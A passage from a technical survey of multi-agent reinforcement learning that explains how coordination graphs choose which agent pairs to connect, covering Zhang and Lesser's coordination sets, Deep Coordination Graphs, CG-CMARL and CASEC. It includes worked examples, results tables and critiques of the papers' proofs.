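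On a test map of the same size, robots with this action earned 6.3, compared with 3.0 for robots that learned together but knew only their own positions. A team that always saw both positions could earn 12.1. The robots with the extra action no longer collided, but only one of them reached its goal. On a larger map both arrived, and they earned 10.0 out of a possible 11.1, although they took about 17 steps instead of 12 or 13. In four of the ten test environments, at least one robot failed to reach its goal. Melo and Veloso explain that the penalties from coordinating would have been too large, so these robots gave up one of the goals.

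The Coordinate action creates a temporary edge in an information graph, because a robot learns where its teammate is but the two do not choose their moves together. Melo and Veloso expect poor results in tasks where an agent needs to know a teammate's action as well as its position. Coordinating Q-learning, a related method from 2010, replaces the extra action with statistical tests, which, according to *Transfer Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, determine when an agent should take information about others into account. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2015) criticizes both methods because the agents still act greedily on their own values when they meet, which can cause conflicts.

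### Four sensors and three targets

Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser still had agents choose actions jointly, but let each agent decide which neighbours to coordinate with. Their test problem was a network of sensors that track moving targets. The sensors earn a reward for a target only if two neighbouring sensors scan its location at the same time.

*Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Zhang and Lesser, 2013) illustrates the problem with four sensors in a chain. Sensors 1 and 2 can both scan a target worth 40, sensors 2 and 3 a target worth 60, and sensors 3 and 4 another target worth 40. Each sensor can scan only one location at a time.

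If the two sensors that track a target split its reward evenly, sensors 2 and 3 each get 30 for tracking the middle target and would each get 20 for tracking an outer one. Independent learners therefore tend to settle on the middle target, for a total of 60, which leaves sensors 1 and 4 without partners. The best plan is to track both outer targets, for a total of 80. (The 2013 paper gives this total as 100, which was correct in an earlier version of the example, where the outer targets were worth 50 each.) The team is unlikely to find the better plan one step at a time, because if only sensors 1 and 2 switch to their shared target, the total falls from 60 to 40.

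Max-sum solves this example exactly because a chain has no cycles. Zhang and Lesser (2011) ran max-sum over the whole network in the earlier version of their method, described in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*. They proved that the team can learn an optimal policy if the agents in each group can together work out the part of the state that none of them controls, such as the positions of the targets. The drawback was that max-sum required a lot of communication for every decision.

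### What an agent could lose without a partner

The 2013 method starts by giving each agent a full list of the agents it can affect or be affected by. In each situation, the agent picks a coordination set from its list, which is the set of partners it will coordinate with. Because a person supplies the lists, agents can drop partners from the graph that the lists define but cannot discover new ones.

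Each agent *i* learns a value $Q_g$ for every group *g* in which it earns rewards. In the sensor network, a group is a pair of neighbouring sensors. The value depends on the agent's recent observations $h_i$, its action $a_i$ and the actions of the others in the group. The agent updates the value as in Sparse Cooperative Q-learning. It also watches what its neighbours do and estimates how likely each of their actions is, given its own observations and action.

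The agent uses these estimates to calculate its *potential expected utility* with a set of partners *C*:

$$PV_i(h_i,a_i,C) = \sum_{g} \max_{a_C} Q_g(h_i,a_i,a_C).$$

In this calculation, the agent assumes that partners inside *C* will choose the actions that suit it best. For partners outside *C*, it averages $Q_g$ over their actions, weighted by the estimated probabilities.

Adding a partner to *C* can never lower this number. The proof takes four steps.

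1. Take one group, and fix the agent's own action and the actions of the partners already in *C*.
2. Before the new partner joins, the agent uses a weighted average over the new partner's actions. Afterwards, it uses the maximum over the same actions.
3. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the value for this group stays the same or rises. This holds for every combination of the other partners' actions, and therefore also for the best combination.
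4. The same is true of every group that includes the new partner, and the other groups do not change. The sum over all groups therefore cannot fall.

The *potential loss in lack of coordination* measures how much the agent could lose by leaving out a set of partners *N*. If $I_i$ is the agent's full list of partners, the loss is

$$L_i(h_i,N) = \max_{a_i} PV_i(h_i,a_i,I_i) - \max_{a_i} PV_i(h_i,a_i,I_i \setminus N).$$

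By the proof above, this loss is never negative, and it cannot shrink when the agent leaves out more partners.

To illustrate the measure, suppose an agent has two possible partners, B and C, and must choose between a risky action and a safe one. Each partner has two actions, 0 and 1, and for now the agent considers the two equally likely.

| Agent's action | Payoff if B plays 0 or 1 | Payoff if C plays 0 or 1 |
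|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 or 0 | 3 or 2 |
| Safe | 6 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

With both B and C in the set, the risky action has a potential expected utility of 10 + 3 = 13. Without C, the agent replaces the 3 with an average of 2.5. Without B, it replaces the 10 with an average of 5.

| Coordination set | Risky | Safe | Potential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| B only | 12.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
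| C only | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Neither | 7.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

Leaving out C does little harm, but leaving out B does much more and also makes the agent switch to the safe action, as in relative overgeneralization.

### Choosing the set

A loss threshold ξ between 0 and 1 controls how many partners the agent drops. In each situation, the agent goes through three steps.

1. It calculates its best potential expected utility with all its partners, its best with none, and the loss from dropping all of them. It multiplies the largest of these numbers, ignoring minus signs, by ξ. The result is the loss it will tolerate.
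2. It finds the largest group of partners that it can drop without exceeding this loss. If several groups of that size qualify, it picks the one with the smallest loss.
3. The partners that remain are its coordination set.

(The formula in the paper repeats the first number and uses the loss from dropping nobody, which is always zero. The version here fits Zhang and Lesser's statement that a threshold of 1 removes all coordination.)

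The largest number in the example is 13, so at a threshold of 0.01 the agent tolerates a loss of 0.13 and keeps both partners. At 0.05 it tolerates a loss of 0.65 and drops C. It drops both partners once the threshold reaches about 0.35.

The loss also depends on how predictable a partner is. Suppose B learns to play 0 in 99% of cases. The risky action is then worth 9.9 + 2.5 = 12.4 with no partners, and the loss from dropping both is only 0.6, so the agent drops both at a threshold of 0.05. The payoffs are the same, but the agent can now predict B's action without messages. An earlier measure by Zhang, Lesser and Sherief Abdallah scored an interaction's importance to the whole system, and it could give a high score to agents that had already learned to work well together.

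A dropped partner still affects an agent's decision, because the agent keeps the average payoff from the missing edge. This can prevent a large loss. In the earlier three-agent chain, deleting the edge between agents 2 and 3 cost the team 4 or 5 of its 10 points. If they had each kept the edge's average payoff, the team would have lost nothing as long as agent 2 expected agent 3 to play 1 more than 20% of the time.

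If only one of two agents chooses to coordinate, it sends messages to the other, which then adds it to its own set. The four-sensor chain depends on this rule. Sensor 2 can earn up to 30 from the middle target and 20 from the outer one, so its potential loss from dropping sensor 1 is zero. Sensor 1 can earn a reward only with sensor 2. If sensor 2 usually scans the middle target, sensor 1 would lose nearly all of its potential 20 by dropping sensor 2, so it keeps sensor 2 in its set. Together they value the outer target at 40, which is more than the 30 sensor 2 could get from the middle one, so sensor 2 switches. Sensors 3 and 4 do the same, and the team earns 80. This works only if each outer pair has scanned together often enough during exploration to learn its target's value.

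### Costs and errors of the measure

The number of possible coordination sets doubles with each additional neighbour. An agent with five neighbours has 32 possible sets, and one with 20 neighbours has more than a million. Wang and colleagues call this exponential growth the method's main limitation, and they avoid it in their own method by scoring each edge separately, using payoff variance.

When every group is a pair, as in the sensor network, the agent does not have to compare all the sets. If its own action is fixed, dropping a partner lowers the potential expected utility by the difference between the maximum and the average payoff on the edge they share, regardless of which other partners it drops. So for each of its actions, the agent can sort its partners by this difference and drop those with the smallest difference first. This shortcut fails when a payoff depends on several partners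 at once, because the loss from dropping one then depends on which others remain.

A more serious problem is that potential expected utility is usually too high. It assumes that every partner in the set will do whatever suits the agent, but those partners have rewards and partners of their own. If B in the example has to play 1 for the sake of another agent, the agent choosing its partners can get at most 9, not 13. It still calculates its tolerated loss from 13, so a threshold of 5% allows a loss of 0.65, or about 7% of 9. Zhang and Lesser therefore warn that the real loss is usually greater than the threshold.

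### Results on four sensor networks

Zhang and Lesser tested the method in simulation on networks of 5, 11, 15 and 20 sensors with two to six targets. Two sensors that tracked a target together received a reward of 80, and each sensor lost 1 for a failed scan. Scanning drained the battery, so a sensor sometimes had to switch off or recharge, with a penalty of 1 for recharging. Sensors correctly reported whether a target was present 80% of the time, and each sensor's policy used at most its last three observations. Each score is an average over 10,000 runs of 200 steps.

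Lower thresholds generally gave better policies but more messages. On the 20-sensor network, though, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the number of messages more than tenfold late in training, while performance fell by only about 5%.

Dropping a few edges can reduce communication so much because it can split a network into separate parts. Max-sum then needs fewer messages per round and fewer rounds, since Zhang and Lesser limited the number of rounds by the longest path within each connected part. By the earlier formula, a chain of 20 agents needs 19 rounds of 39 steps, or 741 steps. If the agents drop every second edge, they form ten pairs, which need a single round of 30 steps. The number of steps falls almost 25-fold, although the share of edges removed rises only from 90% to 95%. Zhang and Lesser report messages rather than edges, so their results do not show what share of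 edges the agents removed.

Lesser and Corkill (2014), in *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, cite this work as evidence that the links in a problem's description are a poor guide to how much agents need to communicate. They describe the loss of performance as slight, which is true of the 20-sensor network. On the 15-sensor network, however, a threshold of 0.05 reduced performance by about 20%, four times what would be expected from the threshold. A team therefore has to find a suitable threshold by experimenting on its own network.

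### Pruning during training or after it

A simpler procedure is to train the team with all its edges and prune them afterwards. To test this, Zhang and Lesser compared two teams on the 20-sensor network. One team learned its policies and coordination sets together. The other learned its policies with full coordination, then stopped learning and used the same algorithm to choose its coordination sets while it acted. Both teams had the same number of learning cycles.

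The team that learned both together performed more than 30% better at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It also sent fewer messages, and more than 80% fewer at the two higher thresholds.

This is probably because agents behave differently once they lose their edges. During full coordination, an agent estimates its neighbours' behaviour while max-sum is guiding their choices. After pruning, some of those neighbours choose without max-sum messages, so the old estimates no longer match their behaviour. A team that prunes as it learns can correct its estimates and find policies that need less communication.

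The second team did not train after its sets were pruned, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of learning the sets during training from the benefit of practising with fewer edges. More training with the reduced sets might have recovered part of the difference.

Learning both at once also made training less steady. At thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, performance on the 20-sensor network sometimes fell before it recovered. Zhang and Lesser attribute these dips to changes in the coordination sets, since an agent's learning problem changes when it gains or loses a partner.

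This can happen in the example with B and C. At a threshold of 0.05, the agent drops B once B plays 0 in 99% of cases. Without the agent's messages, B chooses from its own averages and may play 0 only 80% of the time. The risky action then earns an average of 8 from B instead of 9.9, and performance falls. Once the agent's estimates reflect this change, its potential loss from dropping both partners is 2.5, well above the 0.65 it tolerates, so it takes B back. B may then become predictable again, and the agent may drop it a second time.

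## Neural networks learn the payoffs on a fixed graph (2019 to 2020)

Most of the methods described so far store values in tables, so what a team learns in one situation does not help it in a similar one. Neural networks can estimate values for situations the agents have not met. As Böhmer and colleagues note, Elise van der Pol and Frans Oliehoek had already trained a neural network by 2016 to estimate the payoffs on every edge of a graph of traffic intersections. Two studies from 2019 tested payoffs estimated by neural networks on a wider range of problems. Both used edges chosen by hand or at random before training and kept them fixed afterward.

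### Payoff networks in one-shot games

In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested what such networks can represent in single-step games. Six agents each chose one action and received a shared reward. The researchers gave each edge its own small network and trained the networks together so that their outputs added up to the reward. The training data were 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, so the results do not depend on how well a team explores.

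The four kinds of graph connected no agents, three random pairs that together covered all six agents, six random pairs, or all 15 pairs. The comparison was a joint learner with one output per joint action. The table shows the reward, averaged over ten runs, that a team lost by taking the joint action with the highest estimated value.

| Game | Best reward | No edges (100% removed) | Three pairs (80%) | Six pairs (60%) | Complete graph (0%) | Joint learner |
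|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Aloha | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Platonia | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |

In the Dispersion game, the team must split evenly between two actions. Three separate pairs solve it perfectly, because the two agents in each pair take opposite actions and the team always splits three to three. Six random pairs do worse, despite having twice as many edges. An agent that shares edges with several others pushes them all towards the same action, which can leave the team split four to two.

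In Aloha, six agents on islands in a two-by-three grid decide whether to broadcast by radio. A broadcast earns 2, or loses 1 if a neighbouring island broadcasts too. Only seven of the 15 pairs of islands interfere with each other, and random edges often left some of those seven pairs unconnected. Castellini and colleagues did not test a graph with exactly those seven edges, so the result shows that choosing the wrong edges hurts performance, but not that using few edges does.

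A game in which firefighters choose between nearby houses needed less coordination. Without edges, the networks identified 700 of the 779 best choices across all the situations the firefighters could face. Connecting three random pairs of firefighters raised this to 722, six pairs to 747, and the complete graph to all 779. This was the only game in which the complete graph of pairs recovered the true values with almost no error.

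The Climb game produces relative overgeneralization. The team earns 6 if all six agents choose a risky action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none do. Only the complete graph of pairs found the best joint action, and even its estimate of that action's value was about 3.2 instead of 6. In a least-squares calculation that closely matches the reported errors, the fitted value of the best joint action without edges is 20/9 lower than that of the safe choice. Each edge narrows the gap by 2/9, so the two values are equal at ten edges. Finding the best joint action therefore requires at least 11 of the 15 edges, so no more than 27% can be removed.

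Larger groups did not help here. Networks for all 20 groups of three agents assigned a large negative value to the best joint action. That action is only one of 729, and the networks could fit the values of the others more closely with an inaccurate estimate for this one.

The Platonia game pays 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and nothing otherwise. The networks failed completely on every graph because they gave the highest value to nobody sending. On the complete graph, the best least-squares fit gives a value of 5.6 to nobody sending and 3 to a single sender. Pairwise payoffs can still rank a single sender highest. If sending has a utility of 1 and each pair of senders has a payoff of −2, the total is 1 for one sender, 0 for none or two, and negative for more. The failure therefore comes from giving all 64 joint actions equal weight in the fit. A team that acted on its estimates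 would keep earning nothing and might correct them, but these networks were trained on random actions.

Adding edges reduced the team's reward in the Penalty game. Two of the three actions give the team 6 if every agent chooses the same one, but −6 if agents mix the two. The third gives 3 if everyone chooses it. Teams without edges settled on the third action, while teams with a complete graph chose a joint action with a reward of 0. *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, lists sparse rewards and very tight coordination requirements as reasons for such failures.

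### Deep Coordination Graphs

When each edge has a separate network, that network learns only from the experience of its own two agents, so every pair has to try its combinations of actions for itself. The Deep Coordination Graph (DCG) of Böhmer and colleagues lets all pairs share what they learn, and it also handles tasks with many steps. It chooses a joint action as follows.

1. Each agent feeds its latest observation and its previous action into a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the agent's history in 64 numbers. All agents use the same network, with an extra input that identifies the agent.
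2. One shared layer turns each agent's summary into a utility for each of its actions.
3. Another shared layer takes the summaries of two agents and produces a payoff for every combination of their actions. The same layer serves every edge. It runs once from each agent's side, and DCG averages the two results so that the numbering of the agents makes no difference.
4. Max-sum searches for the greedy joint action, subtracting the average from each message and remembering the best joint action found so far.

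The team also uses max-sum during training. After each episode, it samples 32 of the last 500 episodes and compares the value of each joint action taken with the reward plus the discounted value of the next greedy joint action. Max-sum picks that next action using the current networks, and an older copy of the networks estimates its value. The team then adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Max-sum has no parameters to learn, so the gradient only has to pass through the sum of utilities and payoffs.

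Sharing one layer across all edges saves many parameters. With 13 actions per agent, a single layer that turns two 64-number summaries into an edge's 169 payoffs has 128 · 169 = 21,632 weights, not counting biases. Eight agents on a complete graph have 28 edges, so a separate layer for each edge would bring the total to about 606,000 weights.

### Fewer numbers per edge

Even with a shared layer, most of an edge's payoffs get no direct evidence at each step, so Böhmer and colleagues approximate the table by a sum of *K* products:

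$$q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k(a_i)\, v_k(a_j).$$

The functions $u_k$ and $v_k$ still depend on both agents' histories, but each takes only one agent's action. For *m* actions per agent, the network produces 2*Km* numbers instead of $m^2$. With 13 actions and *K* = 1, this is 26 numbers instead of 169, and the layer has 3,328 weights instead of 21,632. At *K* = 7, the network produces 182 numbers, which is more than the original 169.

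The approximation also makes each update affect more payoffs. With *K* = 1, an update for one pair of actions changes one value of $u$ and one value of $v$, which together affect 25 of the 169 payoffs.

Using a single product for each edge's payoff is less restrictive when the utilities account for part of the value. In the earlier example of two hunters, a joint attempt earns 1, a lone attempt loses 1 and doing nothing earns 0. No single product gives all four values, but adding utilities makes it possible. Each attempt has a utility of −1, and the edge's payoff, which is a single product, adds 3 when both hunters try.

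### Hunting with different graphs

In the hunting task with eight hunters and eight prey, the complete graph still worked under penalties at which a team without edges failed. Böhmer and colleagues ran further comparisons with a penalty of 2 for a lone attempt. QMIX, a widely used method that combines the agents' utilities so that the team's value never falls when one of them rises, earned nothing. QTRAN, which estimates a value for the whole joint action, learned the task but needed more experience than DCG. A complete graph whose edges did not share parameters learned far too slowly. Low-rank payoffs sped up learning at every rank *K* from 1 to 4 without noticeably hurting the result.

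The choice of graph mattered too. Every run with the complete graph of 28 edges solved the task. Böhmer and colleagues also tried a cycle with eight edges (71% fewer) and a line and a star with seven edges each (75% fewer). With each of these three graphs, some runs reached nearly the best return and others received no reward.

Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, pairs of hunters who did not share an edge made the early catches. The hunters then stopped trying to catch prey, so no pair that shared an edge ever made a catch. If catches fall on random pairs, only 29% of them come from pairs that share an edge in the cycle, and 25% from pairs that share one in the line or star.

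These failures are evidence against fixed sparse graphs more than against sparse graphs in general. At most four separate pairs of hunters can catch prey at the same moment, so four edges could be enough if the team could change them as the hunters moved. That would remove 86% of the edges.

A variation of the task tested whether edges also help by sharing information. A hunter could now catch prey alone, but a coin toss at every step decided whether a catch earned 1 or lost 1. An indicator in one corner of the grid showed the result, and only hunters near that corner could see it. Hunters that chose their actions separately had to drive the prey into that corner to catch it safely. With DCG, one hunter could watch the indicator, and its observation could guide the hunters it shared an edge with through their joint payoffs. The complete graph came close to the best possible return. The sparse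 graphs did less well but still beat all the methods in which hunters chose separately. Missing edges did less damage in this variation because, although fewer hunters could use the indicator, the others could still learn to catch prey.

### StarCraft battles

Böhmer and colleagues then turned to a more complex set of tasks from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC. These are small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only the area around that unit. SMAC has 14 scenarios, according to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced its successor. Some have equal armies, some give the enemy extra units, and others require a particular tactic, such as blocking a narrow corridor.

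DCG with full payoff tables performed poorly in these battles, so Böhmer and colleagues used the approximation with *K* = 1. They tested it on five SMAC maps and a sixth that SMAC's designers supplied. In one version, DCG-S, they added a term during training that depends on the full state of the game. This term is the same for every joint action, so the agents do not need it to choose their actions.

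DCG-S clearly beat QMIX on MMM2, a map classed as super hard in SMAC, and learned faster on an easy map where seven units face 32 weaker ones. QMIX did better on a map with only three agents. But a team without edges, given the same extra term, matched DCG-S on every map except the easy one, so the edges do not explain the win over QMIX on MMM2. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that SMAC probably does not suffer much from relative overgeneralization. Because removing every edge made no visible difference on most of these maps, they are a weak test of any method for choosing edges.

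The experiments show that pairwise payoffs can overcome relative overgeneralization in a task with many steps and partial observations, provided that the edges share parameters. Based on these results, Böhmer and colleagues recommend the complete graph when the task's structure is unknown. However, the computation it requires grows with the number of edges, which rises roughly with the square of the team's size, from 28 for eight agents to 1,225 for 50. They proposed letting agents decide in each state whom to coordinate with, but left this to future work.

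A complete graph also has limits, because a sum of utilities and pairwise payoffs cannot represent the values of some games. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) describes one such game, with four agents and two steps. The first agent's opening move selects one of two reward tables, and the reward then depends on how many agents choose action B. DCG valued the opening move incorrectly, while a version that combines the payoffs nonlinearly learned the best strategy.

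### Safety constraints on a complete graph

Fixed complete graphs are still useful for small teams in which any two agents may affect each other. CG-CMARL, which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues published in 2026, uses one to add safety constraints to a navigation task. Each edge has two learned values. $Q_{\text{prim}}$ estimates the reward for the task, and $Q_{\text{cost}}$ estimates the penalty for breaking the constraint, as a number that is zero or negative. The agents use max-sum on the combined value

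$$Q_{\text{aug}} = Q_{\text{prim}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{cost}},$$

where λ sets the weight of safety. Suppose action A has a task value of 10 and a safety value of −5, while action B has 9 and −1. With λ = 0, the agents prefer A. At 0.5, A is worth 7.5 and B is worth 8.5, so they prefer B. The user can change λ after training, so one trained team offers a range of compromises between the task and safety.

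$Q_{\text{cost}}$ has to be trained to estimate the penalties that follow if the agents pursue only the task from the next step onwards. Training it on the assumption that they would avoid penalties above all else would make dangerous actions look safer than they are. The team actually weighs safety at every step, so the estimates are somewhat too pessimistic and make the team more cautious.

The error bound of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, outlined earlier, concerns the largest difference between the learned team value $\hat Q$ and the true one $Q^*$. For values stored in tables, it is

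$$\|\hat Q - Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

- β is the error from splitting the value over edges. It is zero if the rewards split exactly over the pairs and no agent belongs to more than one pair. It can grow if an agent's best action differs from one edge to another, if agents affect each other's movements, or if a reward depends on three agents at once.
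- $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is the error from max-sum, which is zero on a tree.
- The last term is the error from limited data. It halves when the number of samples *n* quadruples.
- Neural networks add a further term, $\epsilon_{\text{NN}}$, for values that they cannot represent exactly.

The bound is too loose to determine how many edges a team should remove. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies β by 100. Converting the resulting value error into lost reward multiplies it by up to another 200, so the bound allows a loss of up to 200 when β is 0.01.

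In the navigation task, *N* agents try to cover *N* landmarks in a square without colliding. Each agent has 25 actions. For ten agents, ten rounds of max-sum take about 280,000 operations. The table compares CG-CMARL at λ = 0.2 with the DCG setting that covered the most landmarks. Collisions are the average number of overlapping pairs of agents per step. All results are averages over two training runs.

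| Agents | Edges | Coverage, CG-CMARL | Collisions, CG-CMARL | Coverage, DCG | Collisions, DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 46.2% | 0.004 | 24.2% | 0.032 |
| 4 | 6 | 38.5% | 0.014 | 24.7% | 0.086 |
| 6 | 15 | 33.9% | 0.043 | 24.2% | 0.143 |
| 10 | 45 | 27.6% | 0.107 | 22.4% | 0.227 |

(The paper's discussion mentions coverage of 70–82% for three agents, but its detailed results contain no figure above 47.6%.)

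CG-CMARL's training reward is a likelier cause of the difference between the two methods than the choice of edges or the safety weight. The reward credits each pair of agents with how much the two improve the team's coverage. The choice of edges cannot explain the difference, because both methods use complete graphs. The safety weight λ is not the main cause either, because with three agents and λ = 0, CG-CMARL does not use $Q_{\text{cost}}$ to choose actions, yet it still covers 47.6% of the landmarks with 0.0055 collisions per step.

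Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that CG-CMARL gives the best available compromises at every team size, but their results for ten agents contain two exceptions. One run of MAPPO, which trains the agents' policies directly without a graph, covered 17.4% of the landmarks with 0.039 collisions per step, and no CG-CMARL setting matched both figures. The other exception is a version of MAPPO with a safety constraint, although its coverage varied widely between the two runs.

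At λ = 1, collisions rise about 16-fold as the team grows from three agents to ten, but the number of pairs rises 15-fold. The chance that a given pair is colliding stays between 0.11% and 0.19%. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest using sparse or changing graphs to reduce computation for larger teams. Since any two agents can collide, a sparse graph would have to gain and lose edges as the agents move.

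## Removing edges whose payoffs vary little (2021 to 2026)

Böhmer and colleagues had left open how a team with neural payoffs could choose its edges in each state. In *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring, for each pair of agents, how much the payoff changes when one agent's partner changes its action. If it hardly changes, the team can drop the edge. The method is called CASEC, short for context-aware sparse coordination graphs.

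### How CASEC chooses edges

At every time step, the team goes through four steps.

1. As in a Deep Coordination Graph, neural networks estimate each agent's utilities and a payoff table for every pair of agents.
2. Each pair gets a score, the *payoff variance*:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big].$$

To score a pair of agents *i* and *j*, the team fixes one action of agent *i* and takes the variance of the payoffs over all of agent *j*'s actions, giving each action the same weight. It repeats this for every action of agent *i* and uses the largest variance as the score. The team then keeps a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest scores, as edges. The edges can change from one step to the next, but their number stays the same. Max-sum searches for the greedy joint action on these edges, by default in five rounds.

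The formula gives each pair of agents two scores, one from each agent's side. *Cyclicity-Regularized Coordination Graphs* (Järnefelt, Kallel and D'Eramo, 2024) restates the method using the larger score for the edge, and the examples below do the same.

In the earlier three-agent chain, edge 1–2 scores 6.25 because agent 1's action 0 yields 5 or 0 depending on agent 2. Edge 2–3 scores 9 because agent 2's action 1 yields 0 or 6 depending on agent 3. A team limited to one edge would therefore keep edge 2–3. This is the better choice if the payoffs stay fixed, since deleting edge 2–3 reduced the team's payoff by more than twice as much on average as deleting edge 1–2.

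During training, the team also tries to make the payoffs vary less. It adds a *sparseness loss* to the usual prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)\,m} \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big],$$

where *n* is the number of agents and *m* the number of actions per agent. This is the average payoff variance over all pairs and actions. Wang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.0001, so that an edge's payoff keeps its variation only where this makes the predictions more accurate.

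Payoff variance takes less computation than Zhang and Lesser's potential loss, but it doesn't account for what the partner is likely to do. In the earlier example, the payoff variance is 25 for the edge to B and 0.25 for the edge to C, and both measures rank B first. If B plays 0 in 99% of cases, the potential loss from dropping B becomes small, but the payoff variance is still 25 because the formula gives B's two actions equal weight. CASEC can therefore use an edge on a partner whose action the agent could have predicted.

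The team also has to compute every pair's payoff table before it can decide which edges to drop, so removing edges shortens only the max-sum step. In Wang and colleagues' timings, action selection with 80% of edges removed took only 3% to 9% less time than on the complete graph. Robots could save more by sending fewer messages, but a payoff depends on both agents' histories, so two robots have to share those histories before they can tell whether they need an edge.

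### Two tables with the same score

A high payoff variance does not always mean that two agents need to coordinate. In the two tables below, agent *i* chooses the row and agent *j* chooses the column.

| Matching payoffs | *j* plays 0 | *j* plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *i* plays 0 | 4 | 0 |
| *i* plays 1 | 0 | 4 |

| One-sided payoffs | *j* plays 0 | *j* plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *i* plays 0 | 4 | 0 |
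| *i* plays 1 | 4 | 0 |

Every row in both tables contains a 4 and a 0, with mean 2 and variance 4, so both edges score 4. With the matching payoffs, neither agent can tell which action is better without knowing the other's action. With the one-sided payoffs, agent *j* should play 0 whatever agent *i* does, and agent *i*'s action makes no difference.

The solution is to separate what each agent contributes alone from what the two contribute together. In an alternative version of their method, Wang and colleagues score the *utility difference*

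$$\delta_{ij}(a_i,a_j) = q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) - q_i(a_i) - q_j(a_j).$$

For the one-sided payoffs, agent *j*'s utility can be 4 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. Subtracting this utility from the payoffs leaves zero in every cell, so the score falls to 0. For the matching payoffs, each agent's actions are equally good on average, so their utilities are equal. Subtracting them shifts every payoff by the same constant, and the score stays at 4.

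The same correction reverses the ranking in the three-agent chain. On edge 2–3, agent 2 earns an average of 0.5 from action 0 and 3 from action 1, while agent 3 earns an average of 0 from action 0 and 3.5 from action 1. Moving these averages into the agents' utilities reduces the variance on the edge from 9 to about 1.6. On edge 1–2, the variance falls only from 6.25 to about 5.1, so the team now keeps edge 1–2 and drops edge 2–3. Agent 3 plays 1 because its utility is higher for that action. Agents 1 and 2 also play 1, because both playing 1 gives 4 + 3, while both playing 0 gives 5 + 0.5. The team earns the full 10 with only one edge, whereas without the correction agent 1 would have to guess.

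This works only if the utilities contain the individual effects, which training does not guarantee. The prediction error depends on the sum of utilities and payoffs, so the networks can store agent *j*'s preference for action 0 in either. If the preference is in the payoff function, dropping the edge removes agent *j*'s reason to play 0. The high payoff variance then correctly indicates that dropping the edge would hurt the team, although the loss has nothing to do with coordination.

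The sparseness loss encourages the model to represent the effects of a single agent's action in that agent's utility. With the one-sided payoffs, the variance averaged over both agents' sides is 2, and moving agent *j*'s preference into its utility reduces this to 0 without changing any prediction. With the matching payoffs, the average variance is 4, and no change in the utilities can lower it without making the predictions worse. Even the simpler score can therefore begin to distinguish the two cases during training.

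### What a low variance guarantees

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their score. In the published abstract of *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (ICLR 2022), they say they prove that the smaller an edge's payoff variance, the less likely removing the edge is to change the chosen actions. The proof in the October 2021 draft does not establish this.

Agent *j* adds the message μ from the edge being considered for removal to all its other messages, then picks the action with the highest total. Without μ, the best action's total exceeds the next best by some *gap*. If the largest and smallest values of μ differ by less than this gap, agent *j* chooses the same action with or without the edge.

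The draft then derives a lower bound on the probability that the choice stays the same:

$$\frac{2}{m}\left[\frac{(\bar\mu - \min\mu)(\max\mu - \bar\mu)}{\big(\zeta_{ij} + 2A^2 + 2\sqrt{A^2(A^2+\zeta_{ij})}\big)^2} - 1\right].$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the message's values, and *A* is the most that agent *i* could lose by sticking to one action instead of responding to agent *j*.

The numerator and denominator of the fraction have different units. The numerator is a product of two payoffs. The expression in the large brackets of the denominator is already in squared payoffs, because $\zeta_{ij}$ is a variance, but the draft squares it again. Multiplying all rewards by ten would therefore make the fraction 100 times smaller, even though the agents would make the same choices. The mistake probably comes from the symbol σ, which stands for a variance in some lines of the proof and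 a standard deviation in others.

The step that bounds the gap is a more serious problem. The draft replaces the square of the gap with $2m$ times the variance of μ, using an inequality that limits how far apart $m$ numbers with a given variance can be. This inequality applies to the values of μ, but the gap depends on the other messages and can be any size. With five actions, a variance of 0.01 and a gap of 1, the draft replaces a squared gap of 1 with 0.1, and the bound comes out too high. The step fails whenever the variance is small compared with the gap, which is when the edge should be safe to remove.

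Removing the extra square fixes the units, but the bound still cannot show that edges with lower variance are safer to remove. If every payoff and message on the edge becomes ten times smaller, the numerator and the denominator both become 100 times smaller, so the bound does not change.

A weaker guarantee does follow, using the same inequality where it applies.

1. For each action of agent *j*, the message μ is a maximum over agent *i*'s actions. Each candidate is a payoff plus a number that does not depend on agent *j*. If agent *j* switches actions, the maximum can change by no more than the largest change within any one row of the payoff table.
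2. In a row of *m* numbers with variance *v*, the largest and smallest differ by at most $\sqrt{2mv}$.
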